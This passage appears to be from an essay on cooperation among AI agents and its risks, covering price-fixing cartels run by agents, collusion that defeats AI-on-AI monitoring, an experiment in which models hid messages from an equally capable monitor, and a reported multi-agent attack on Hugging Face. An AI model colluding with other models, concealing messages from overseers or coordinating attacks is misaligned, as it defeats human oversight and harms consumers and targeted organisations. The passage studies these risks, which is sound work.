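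Institutions that help agents cooperate can just as easily help them run a cartel. A device that enforces promises can enforce a promise to keep prices high. Dafoe and colleagues mention that reputation systems on the dark web help criminals trust each other, and Hadfield and Koh suggest that one company might sell agents to competing firms because those agents are good at keeping prices high together. Regulators therefore have to decide which agreements to enforce and which to forbid.

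Collusion could also defeat some safety measures. Many proposals for supervising AI use one model to check another, and they fail if the two cooperate against the supervisor. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, one model had to hide a message for another in innocent-looking text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded 26 per cent of the time and the older GPT-3.5 18 per cent. Because the researchers assigned the task, the results show some ability to collude but not whether the models were inclined to. Much stronger models now exist. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many agents had coordinated in the July attack on Hugging Face. This shows that agents can work together against an outsider, but not whether social motives led them to.

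Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless hypothesize that large and widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate usually do more good than harm. They argue that cooperation benefits the cooperators directly, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect. Improvements in coercion also tend to cancel out when everyone gets them, just as two chess players who both train end up about as evenly matched as before. Finally, they argue from history that large cooperative groups seem to have done better than small parasitic ones.

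The direct benefit is no guarantee, since customers in the pricing example lose more than sellers gain. The hypothesis also depends on who gets the improvements. If only sellers have capable agents, drivers have little protection beyond competition law. If drivers have agents too, those agents can compare prices and send drivers to the cheaper station. Hadfield and Koh expect this easier searching to intensify competition. A seller would then win more customers by undercutting its rival, so sellers would need more concern for each other to keep prices high.
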